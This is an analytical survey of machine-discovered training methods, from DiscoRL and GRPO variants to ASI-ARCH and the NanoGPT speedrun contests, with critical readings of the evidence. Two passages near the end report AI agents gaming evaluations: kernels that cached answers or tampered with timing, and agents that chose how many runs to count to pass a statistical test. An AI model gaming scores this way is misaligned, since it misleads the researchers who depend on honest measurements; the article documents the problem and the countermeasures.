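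It is unclear whether DiscoPOP would beat DPO in a comparison by another group. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later search that optimized losses on simulated robot tasks and then transferred them to language models. This search changed a different part of the objective than DiscoPOP did, so researchers could combine the two results.

### From meta-gradients to DiscoRL

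In reinforcement learning, an agent has no right answers to learn from, only rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. An update rule turns this experience into weight changes. DQN, a rule that DeepMind researchers designed by hand, trains a network to predict the future reward from each action. The target for a prediction is

reward + γ · (highest prediction in the next situation),

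where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a highest next prediction of 10, the target is 10.9. People chose both what the network predicts and how to compute the target, and a search can change either.

Meta-gradients apply gradient-based meta-learning to such a rule. If the rule has settings θ, one update changes the agent's weights from w to w′ = w + U(w, θ), and the agent then earns an average reward J. By the chain rule,

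dJ/dθ = (dJ/dw′) · (dU/dθ).

Suppose that raising one setting by 0.1 would have moved a weight 0.02 further, and that J rises by 5 for each unit of that weight. The higher setting would then have increased the reward by 0.1, so the outer loop raises it. Early work used this method to adjust a few numbers, such as γ, in a human-written rule.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the whole learning rule with a neural network, the Learned Policy Gradient. An outer training loop determined both what agents should predict and how they should learn from those predictions. The team trained the rule on simple tasks, including small grid worlds, then used it to train agents on Atari games. In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues instead evolved loss functions represented as readable graphs of basic operations.

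DiscoRL, published in Nature in 2025, is a much larger version of the neural approach. Its meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and keeps a memory throughout the agent's training. It outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions, and the agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the outer loop can determine how they are used. Because the meta-network doesn't take in the game's images, one rule can train agents with different inputs, controls and network designs.

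The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Hundreds of agents play in separate environments and update their weights with the same meta-network.
2. The system measures how well the updated agents perform and computes meta-gradients by differentiating through their updates.
3. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved the agents.
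4. When an agent has taken a set number of steps, between 20 million and 200 million, an untrained agent replaces it. The rule therefore has to work both early and late in training.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a discovered reinforcement-learning rule. Disco57 trained on 57 Atari games. Disco103 added the games in ProcGen and DMLab-30, for a total of 103. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that training Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best version of Disco57 needed about 34 billion game steps.

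Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beats or competes with the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks. The agents in the Atari tests started from scratch, but their learning rule had been trained on the same games, so tests on unseen games are better evidence that the rule is general. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which it had not trained on, and the team also tested both versions of the rule on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules improved as the number and variety of training games grew.

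### Outside tests of DiscoRL

Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks, using five agents per rule and 4 million steps per agent. The table gives average final scores (higher is better). It also includes GREMLIN, a rule that Gaspard trained by DiscoRL's method on 16 randomly generated games.

| Task | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
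| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six, including two Atari games that Disco103 had trained on. But the agents in this test were small networks that read numbers from the game's memory, while DiscoRL had learned with large networks that read images and trained for far longer. The result shows that Disco103's advantage doesn't carry over to every setting, but it is weak evidence about large agents.

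GREMLIN took about 616 GPU-hours to train. It beat an untrained rule on all 26 games in Gaspard's tests but did worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table. Training on random games therefore helped, although one training run isn't enough to tell how much better the approach would do with more computing.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined what Disco103's memory does. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, agents achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, agents reached that level only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards, though a designer could also solve this problem by rescaling the rewards.

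Another apparent advantage of Disco103 depended on the setup. When Luo reversed the controls partway through training, Disco103's agents recovered much better than DQN's. But DQN also trains on stored experience, and its store still held games from before the switch. When Luo gave DQN a store of the same capacity as Disco103's, it recovered slightly better than Disco103. Emptying the store at the switch increased DQN's lead.

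### Language models that rewrite the rules

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit the source code of three standard reinforcement-learning rules, DQN, PPO and SAC. The search first changes one component at a time, such as the loss or the way the agent explores, and later changes several together. Each candidate first gets a run of 50,000 steps. Promising ones get two runs of 200,000 steps, and five finalists get three runs of a million. The team estimates that testing 230 candidates this way took 87 GPU-hours, compared with 1,330 for full tests of all of them.

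The final programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of rule and task. For SAC, the median gain was 39.8%, but much of that came from improving a weak baseline. When the search started from widely used open-source versions of SAC, on nine of the tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the search raised the score of the team's own version from 5,094 to 9,054, and that of the open-source version from 11,002 to 11,065.

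Chance also affects the largest gains. On a task where a robot arm picks up and moves an object, the average score rose 141-fold, from 6.8 to 964.7. The three runs behind the new average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the program learned the task in only one of them.

The edited code shows what the search changed. It replaced the squared error in the network's value predictions with a "robust" loss, which gives large errors less influence, in 16 of the 17 final SAC programs and all five PPO programs. Hand-designed rules already use such losses, and Gaspard's DQN includes one. Reading the code also helped when a search failed. When one program improved by only 1.4%, Li and colleagues saw that the search had left three of its components unchanged. Starting again from open-source code gave a gain of 27.3%.

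### Variants of GRPO for training language models

A common rule for teaching language models to solve math problems is GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then computes the advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of eight answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, then μ = 0.125 and σ = 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

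*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system in which agents based on Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to GRPO, write the code and analyze the results. The team tested GRPO and 63 variants on a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 5,000 training problems. The weighted average over six math tests rose from 47.8 with GRPO to 52.5 with the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO.

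Most of that gain comes from one small test, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It has 30 problems, and the model gets credit for a problem if at least one of 32 attempts is right. The number solved rose from 8 to 13, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points. Of the three scores on tests that allowed one attempt per problem, one rose by 1.2 points and the other two fell slightly. POISE also used the weighted average to choose which variants to develop, so the winner's score is probably due in part to luck.

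The best variant has two main changes, "analytic-variance scaling" and "validity masking". The scaling replaces σ with

√(average of r² − μ²),

which is the standard deviation written in another way. In the example with eight answers, it again gives 0.331. The formula differs from GRPO's only in details such as a minimum value, which matters when rewards barely vary. Xia and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points for the variant with this scaling alone. That gain must come from the minimum, from other changes in the same variant, such as stricter rules for the format of answers, or from chance.

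Validity masking keeps training from reinforcing wrong answers just because other answers in the group are in the wrong format. Suppose a group has two wrong answers in the right format, which earn 0.1 each, and six answers in the wrong format, which earn 0. The average reward is 0.025, so the two wrong answers get a positive advantage and become more likely. Validity masking computes the average only from answers in the right format, which gives the two wrong answers an advantage of 0.

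In a separate search, the team asked for shorter answers without a loss of accuracy. One of the ten variants cut the average length by 29%, from 474 to 336 words, and raised the weighted score to 51.7. All these experiments used one small model and math problems, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the variants may not work for other models or tasks.

Researchers have also improved GRPO by removing parts of it. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) drops PPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, but still compares answers within a group. The simpler rule beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks, so beating GRPO is not strong evidence that automated search does better than people. A fairer test would compare POISE's variants with the best hand-designed ones under the same training budget.

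### Readable formulas and actual use

Researchers have had to run experiments to understand Disco103 because it can't be read as a formula. Oh and colleagues found that some of DiscoRL's unlabeled predictions anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's future actions will be, and Luo used experiments to study the rule's memory. DiscoPOP's loss is a formula, so a user can find the hill in it with a calculator.

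Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared ways of searching for these rules. With so few comparisons, it is hard to say whether DiscoRL's performance justifies the loss of readability.

DeepMind released Disco103 and its code under an open license. Gaspard and Luo used the rule for research on small tasks. Luo names PPO and GRPO, both designed by people, as the objectives used in reinforcement learning for language models. It is unclear whether any company has trained a product with Disco103, DiscoPOP or one of POISE's variants.

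## Training experiments with discovered activation functions and network architectures

Loss functions and optimizers are used during training, but activation functions and architectures are part of the network, so they also affect how fast the finished model runs and how much memory it needs.

An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to each number between two matrix multiplications. Without one, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying an input by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying it by the single matrix W₂W₁. For years the most common choice was ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

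A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of similar blocks with two steps each. In the attention step, the block computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes those tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. The feedforward step then computes W₂ f(W₁x) for each token separately, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token and f is the activation function.

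### Swish and the gated units

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le at Google built candidate functions from basic operations, as they describe in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017). They trained a small image network with each candidate and scored it by accuracy. Their best find was Swish:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(x), with sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Swish is almost the same as ReLU for large positive or negative inputs. For example, its output is 4.97 at x = 5 and −0.03 at x = −5. In between, it is smooth and dips slightly below zero, to −0.27 at x = −1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two bigger networks by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points.

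Researchers had already proposed Swish before the search found it. Hendrycks and Gimpel described the function in 2016, in their paper on a similar function called GELU, and Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya tested it in reinforcement learning in early 2017. PyTorch uses the earlier name, SiLU. The search therefore rediscovered a little-used function and gave more people a reason to try it.

Most language models use Swish inside a gate. In 2020, Noam Shazeer replaced f(W₁x) in the feedforward step, where f is the activation function, with f(W₁x) · (Vx), where V is another matrix. With Swish as f, if W₁x is 2 and Vx is 3, the result is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If W₁x is −4 and Vx is still 3, the result is −0.22, so the gate is nearly closed. Meta's Llama models and many others use this unit, called SwiGLU. Its success owes little to the search that found Swish, because Shazeer designed the gate by hand and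 a version with GELU did about as well in his tests.

### From the Evolved Transformer to Primer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to design whole blocks, starting from the standard transformer and scoring candidates on translation. The best design added convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbors. At a small size, it matched the quality of a standard transformer while using about 38% fewer parameters. Google used the design in Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot it described in 2020, but the design didn't become standard.

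*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a lower-level search, in which each candidate was a program made of operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. The search again started from a transformer, and a mutation could insert, delete or change one operation. Each candidate got the same small training budget and was then scored on how well it predicted text. A slower design completed fewer training steps within that budget, so it had to learn more from each step to compete.

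Two changes accounted for most of the gain. One was squared ReLU, max(0, x)², which turns 3 into 9 and 0.5 into 0.25. It is closely related to the gated units: with ReLU in the gate and V equal to W₁, the gated formula becomes max(0, z) · z, which is squared ReLU. The other was a short convolution after the matrix multiplications that produce queries, keys and values. For the query at position t, it computes

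q′ₜ = a · qₜ + b · qₜ₋₁ + c · qₜ₋₂,

with separate learned weights a, b and c for each feature. A key for "York" can then include some information about the "New" before it, which may help attention find phrases rather than single words.

So and colleagues reported that, at 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter as much training compute as Google's original T5 transformer to perform equally well. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third as much as a standard transformer to match its performance on tasks with one example in the prompt.

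Of Primer's changes, other developers mostly adopted squared ReLU, which takes one more multiplication per number than ReLU. Nvidia uses it in its Nemotron models, and entrants use it in the training speedruns covered in the next section. Short convolutions on queries, keys and values are also common in newer attention designs, but other research led to them too, so it is unclear how much Primer influenced their use.

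### Testing variants under equal conditions

Earlier in 2021, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by Narang, Chung and colleagues compared dozens of published Transformer variants in one codebase, using the same data and mostly the same settings. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes or came from people who had worked in that codebase, which suggests that many published gains depended on implementation details.

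Narang and colleagues compared changes to the Transformer and found that SwiGLU was one of those that helped, while Swish without the gate made little difference. The Evolved Transformer didn't reach a lower pretraining loss than the standard Transformer. The researchers didn't retune the hyperparameters for each variant, which may have put some variants at a disadvantage. The Primer team tested its own design in several codebases to see whether the gains carried over.

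### Why gains shrink in larger models

Designs found on small networks can fail to help larger ones for the same reasons that optimizers can. For example, a candidate may have scored well by chance, or the runs may have been too short to show the final ranking. A larger network may also learn from its training data what the new design builds in, such as information about neighboring tokens.

A search can also adapt its candidates to the small task. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions, starting from ReLU. They trained tiny networks on made-up formulas with inputs from one range, such as 0 to 0.5, and scored them on another, such as 0.5 to 1. The search first rediscovered known functions, including Swish and GELU. Later candidates also used statistics from the other examples in the batch,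 which raised their scores but made the functions depend on the test data.

One of these, which the team named Turbulent, had less than a third of ReLU's error on the made-up formulas. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 73.5% for ReLU. The best find overall came from earlier in the search:

f(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx)).

Networks using the discovered activation function scored 88.7% on CLRS-30, compared with 87.4% for GELU and 86.2% for ReLU. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned algorithms on small inputs can handle larger ones. On ImageNet, the function scored 73.9%, slightly below GELU's 74.5%. Vitvitskyi and colleagues don't claim to have improved a language model with it.

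### ASI-ARCH's 105 designs

The largest published claim of this kind concerns linear attention. In ordinary attention, every token looks at all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory matrix M of fixed size. The basic version adds each new value v under its key k:

M ← M + vkᵀ.

DeltaNet, a human design, first checks what the memory already returns for that key:

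M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

If the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1 and the new value is 5, the basic version returns 8 after the update, while DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 5. Gated DeltaNet also lets old content fade.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models propose changes to DeltaNet, write the code, train the network and analyze the result. A third of each design's score comes from a language model that judges qualities such as novelty and elegance, and the rest comes from training loss and test accuracy. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the network probably has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

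The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours and went through three stages:

1. The search trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them passed its filters.
2. The team trained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters. It calls 105 of them state of the art.
3. Five designs went on to 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens.

The table gives average accuracy at the largest size. The search had used the first eight tests to score candidates, and the other six were new.

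| Design | 8 search tests | 6 new tests | All 14 | Gain over DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | +0.97 |
| Average of the five | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | +0.56 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that their best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong human design. But 0.97 is the best of five results, and their average, 0.56, is a fairer comparison with Mamba2's single figure. The best design also gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the new tests.

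### Noise and weak baselines

Early readers suspected that the top designs had been lucky, and the published results partly support this. The results have no error bars, and Gated DeltaNet scores 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet, although its designers presented it as an improvement. Most of that gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which always answering "yes" scores about 62%. DeltaNet scored 60.6% and Gated DeltaNet 54.0%, both below that level, so BoolQ is weak evidence about the quality of either model.

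The perplexity results are better evidence. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The best design had a perplexity of 15.77 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2, so it is probably better than the baselines for a given amount of training text.

It is less clear that the new designs are better for a given amount of computing. The five finalists used at least 40% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time.

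The choice of optimizer may affect loss as much as the architecture does. ASI-ARCH used AdamW, and at 340 million parameters its 105 designs had training losses 0.008 to 0.077 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet, both designed by humans, at a similar size. Gated DeltaNet's loss was 0.083 lower with AdamW but only 0.004 lower with Muon. Muon might also reduce the advantage of ASI-ARCH's designs over Gated DeltaNet.

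Xu and colleagues also list two different final losses for the DeltaNet baseline at 20 million parameters, 4.575 in one table and 4.386 in another, and it is unclear why. More than half of the 105 designs, including the eventual winner, have losses above 4.386.

Results at 20 million parameters were a poor guide to results at 340 million. ContentSharpRouter, one of the five finalists, had a loss 0.255 below Gated DeltaNet's at the smaller size and 0.054 below at the larger. Among the 105 designs, the one with the highest accuracy at 340 million had been only 0.4 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet at 20 million. The team used 500 questions per test for the 20-million-parameter models, so chance alone would typically shift the seven-test average by about 0.8 points.

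Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. A design counts as state-of-the-art if it beats fixed baselines, not the best earlier design, so the same growth would occur if the search learned nothing and each candidate had a constant 6% chance of success.

The team addressed part of the criticism in a revised paper. The first version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, claimed to demonstrate superintelligence in AI research, but the new title and abstract no longer use this wording. The team also reran the search twice on a smaller scale, and the two runs reached similar scores. This suggests that the search process is repeatable, but the reruns don't test the results at 1.3 billion parameters.

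In another new test, the team turned patterns from the 105 designs into rules for changing other architectures. The rules raised GLA's score by 2.05 points, Mamba2's by 0.35 and HGRN2's by 0.14. The improved GLA still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2, so the rules mostly helped a weaker design catch up.

A language model sorted the components of ASI-ARCH's designs by origin and traced about half to the research literature. It classified 10% of all components as original, but only 7% of those in the best 105 designs, which mostly combine gates and convolutions.

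### A search with matched compute

Liu, An and colleagues ran a smaller search with stricter comparisons in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). They gave every design the same total training compute, so designs that needed more compute per token trained on less text. The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a human-designed architecture from 2026.

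Sixteen agents, all based on GPT-6 Astra, had different scientific backgrounds written into their instructions, and the system gave more turns to those whose ideas had worked. In 80 rounds they tested 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements the memory matrix with a vector that contributes the same information to every query, while the matrix supplies the part that depends on the query. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent reversed the order, so the matrix only had to learn what the vector did not capture.

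| Change from Gated DeltaNet-2 | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Wikipedia articles | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA | −4.4% | −1.6% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Common-sense questions | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |

At the larger size, Context-First DeltaNet beat all three human-designed baselines in every category, which is better evidence of transfer than ASI-ARCH offers. But it lost most of its advantage in finding planted facts. The gain on common-sense questions partly reflects a weak result for Gated DeltaNet-2, which scored lower than the two older baselines.

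Liu and colleagues also repeated the search without the scientific backgrounds, and the best candidate's score fell from 1.04 to 0.54. This comparison uses only one run of each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Searched designs in released models

Other searches arrange known blocks instead of inventing new ones. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) searched at small scale for designs that mix block types, then scaled up the best. It reports gains in average accuracy of up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 and earlier baselines, at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar task to 11 agents with a 24-hour budget. It reports that the resulting 14 designs beat both Llama 3.2 and Composer's designs at 1 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has advanced "neural network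 building blocks" but gives no figures.

Liquid AI used an automated search to choose the mix of short convolutions and attention in its LFM2 models, released in 2025. The search measured speed and memory use on the target devices and chose from blocks that people had designed.

It is unclear whether any released model uses a design from ASI-ARCH or from Liu and colleagues' agents. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear combine ordinary attention with forms of linear attention that people designed. One reason for caution is that methods that really avoid quadratic scaling do worse on tests of ability, according to *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*. Neither search included an ordinary transformer among its main baselines at 1.3 billion parameters.

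## Contests and controlled trials of machine-found training recipes

A training recipe includes the model's architecture, the data, the optimizer, the step size and many other settings. Researchers have used automated search to find individual parts of a recipe for years. In 2026, AI agents worked on whole recipes in public contests where people had been cutting training times for almost two years.

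### Data mixtures

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and have to decide how much to take from each. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues use small models to choose the shares for a large one:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, and compare its loss on each source with the reference model's. Multiply each source's share by exp(e), where e is how far the proxy is behind (0 if it is ahead), and rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
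3. Repeat step 2 throughout the proxy's training, average the shares, and train the large model on that mixture.

Suppose two sources each have a share of 50%, and the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference model's on the first source and equal to it on the second. The first share becomes 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 before rescaling and 55% afterwards. The method compares the proxy with the reference model because using the proxy's loss alone would favor text that no model can predict, such as random strings.

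The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, the new mixture raised the large model's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture, and the model reached the default's accuracy in about 38% of the training steps. But the recommended mixture depends heavily on the proxy model. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised the share of one collection of web pages from 11% to 61%, while a 1-billion-parameter proxy gave that collection only 12% and gave the largest share, 33%, to a different web collection.

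*RegMix* (2024), by Qian Liu, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues, replaces the proxy with many tiny training runs. The team trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on different mixtures, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. They could then check thousands of other mixtures in moments and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss. A weighted sum of the shares would always favor taking all the text from one source, and a combination of small decision trees predicted loss more accurately. When the team trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures, the one the formula had picked did best. RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computing.

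The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size. This assumption could fail if, for example, a large run uses up a small source and has to repeat it, which a tiny run never does.

In *Aioli* (2024), Mayee Chen and colleagues later tested several such methods, including DoReMi, on models with 160 million parameters. None consistently beat the simplest baseline, which takes the same amount of text from every source.

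### Schedules for the step size

Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains a group of networks in parallel and adjusts their step sizes along the way. From time to time, it replaces the weights and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, then changes the settings slightly, for example by multiplying the step size by 0.8 or 1.2. The step sizes that the winning network used over the course of training form a schedule that nobody chose in advance. The method raised an agent's average score on a set of 3D games from 93% to 106% of human level.

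Population-based training favors settings that bring immediate progress. Reducing the step size usually lowers the loss at once, even when a larger one would eventually lead to a better network, so the method tends to reduce it too early. DeepMind researchers later found that these early reductions made the method worse than ordinary schedules on ImageNet, and they developed a version that performed as well as those schedules.

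The multi-power law, which Kairong Luo and colleagues published in 2025, takes the whole run into account. It predicts the loss after t steps as

L(t) = L₀ + A · S(t)^(−α) − D(t),

where S(t) is the sum of all the step sizes so far, and L₀, A and α are constants fitted to a few training runs. D(t) is the extra drop from reducing the step size. It is 0 while the step size stays constant, and each reduction adds a contribution that grows over the following steps. A large step size therefore makes S grow quickly, while an early reduction gives D more time to build up, and the best schedule balances the two.

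Because the prediction is a formula, a computer can adjust the schedule by gradient descent without training more networks. The resulting schedule keeps the step size high for a long time and then reduces it. In tests on models with up to 400 million parameters, it beat the widely used cosine schedule, which lowers the step size smoothly throughout training. It also ended with a slightly lower loss than a similar schedule that people had already designed.

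### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known contest for whole recipes is the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a small language model on web text, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text wins. The baseline, a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes. Competitors had cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the main contributors.

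METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code. By then the record time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6 (the factors multiply). Most of the speedup came from bringing an old recipe up to date. Inventions became more common later, rising from one in the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, to a third of the records since January 2025.

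Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a person. One agent, from the company Hiverge, made three changes to number formats, skip connections and the optimizer's code, which together saved about two seconds by the contributor's rough estimate. Another, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the recipe's settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate in depth, but found them similar to typical human records from the same period. Nobody has disclosed how much the agents' runs cost, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided them.

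The contest's past records also provide tests with known answers. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. If one record took 200 seconds and the next took 180, an agent that reached 196 would have recovered 20% of the speedup. Across 19 such tasks, no agent averaged more than 20% without hints. Agents did better when given a description of the change, but still struggled to reproduce it. The models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. A year later, agents were improving on the latest records.

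### Autoresearch and Recursive's system

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a minimal research loop that runs on a single GPU. An agent edits one training file, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its loss in bits per byte. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else (*autoresearch*, An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026).

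Karpathy ran a loop of this kind on nanochat, his larger training project. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the agent found about 20 changes that worked together and carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. The larger model was a new test, so this result is better evidence than a low score on the smaller model.

A loop that keeps every improvement needs to be compared with random search, since some random changes also lower the loss. The blog post *research loops* made this comparison on a small scale, repeating each search ten times and including a baseline that picked random settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark made steady progress, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the random baseline.

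Recursive, a company founded to build AI that improves itself, tested a more elaborate system on both contests and on Nvidia's kernel benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. The system runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks whether apparent gains come from luck or faults in the scoring. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claims a new record on each.

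| Test | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The autoresearch result is the most informative of the three. Its baseline came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the same task. Recursive removed some minor tricks that had unfairly improved the project's score, then averaged the baseline over ten runs. The new recipe reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight search about 1.3 times as fast as the project's best recipe. It combined changes to the architecture, optimizer and compiler settings, and one of the largest gains came from a better memory for the most recent tokens.

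The speedrun gain of 2.2 seconds is less impressive, because it is under 3% and other competitors had already cut the time by about 6 seconds between March and June. On SOL-ExecBench, Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, but CompoundingKernel has since scored higher.

BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a summary of the company's findings, reports attempts to exploit the scoring in all three tests, most of them on SOL-ExecBench. Some kernels stored answers and returned them later instead of computing them, and others interfered with the timing. In response, Recursive added stricter automatic checks as the search went on.

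Recursive also started the autoresearch task from a plain transformer with AdamW, to see whether its system depended on Karpathy's well-tuned starting point. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly below the public project's best. But the company notes that this doesn't prove the system discovered its improvements independently, because its language models may already have learned the public techniques.

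### Prime Intellect's trial without the internet

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open AI models, tried to reduce this reliance on public work. It used a second speedrun track, in which competitors may change only the optimizer, schedules, starting weights and some settings. The entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. In May 2026, two of its agents took part with access to other people's entries. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

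For the next trial, in August, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 research runs by 18 models. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps to train the 124-million-parameter model. They knew that a better recipe existed but not what it was. The lowest step count claimed in the public contest was 2,600, in an entry still awaiting acceptance.

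To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, with random seeds it couldn't change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe has about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck alone, which implies that the loss typically varies by about 0.0013 between runs. The rule exists because some agents in earlier trials had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to count. The eight seeds stay the same, however, so an agent that submits many recipes could still pass with one that happens to suit them.

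The table shows six of the models, with their records after 24 hours and at the end.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

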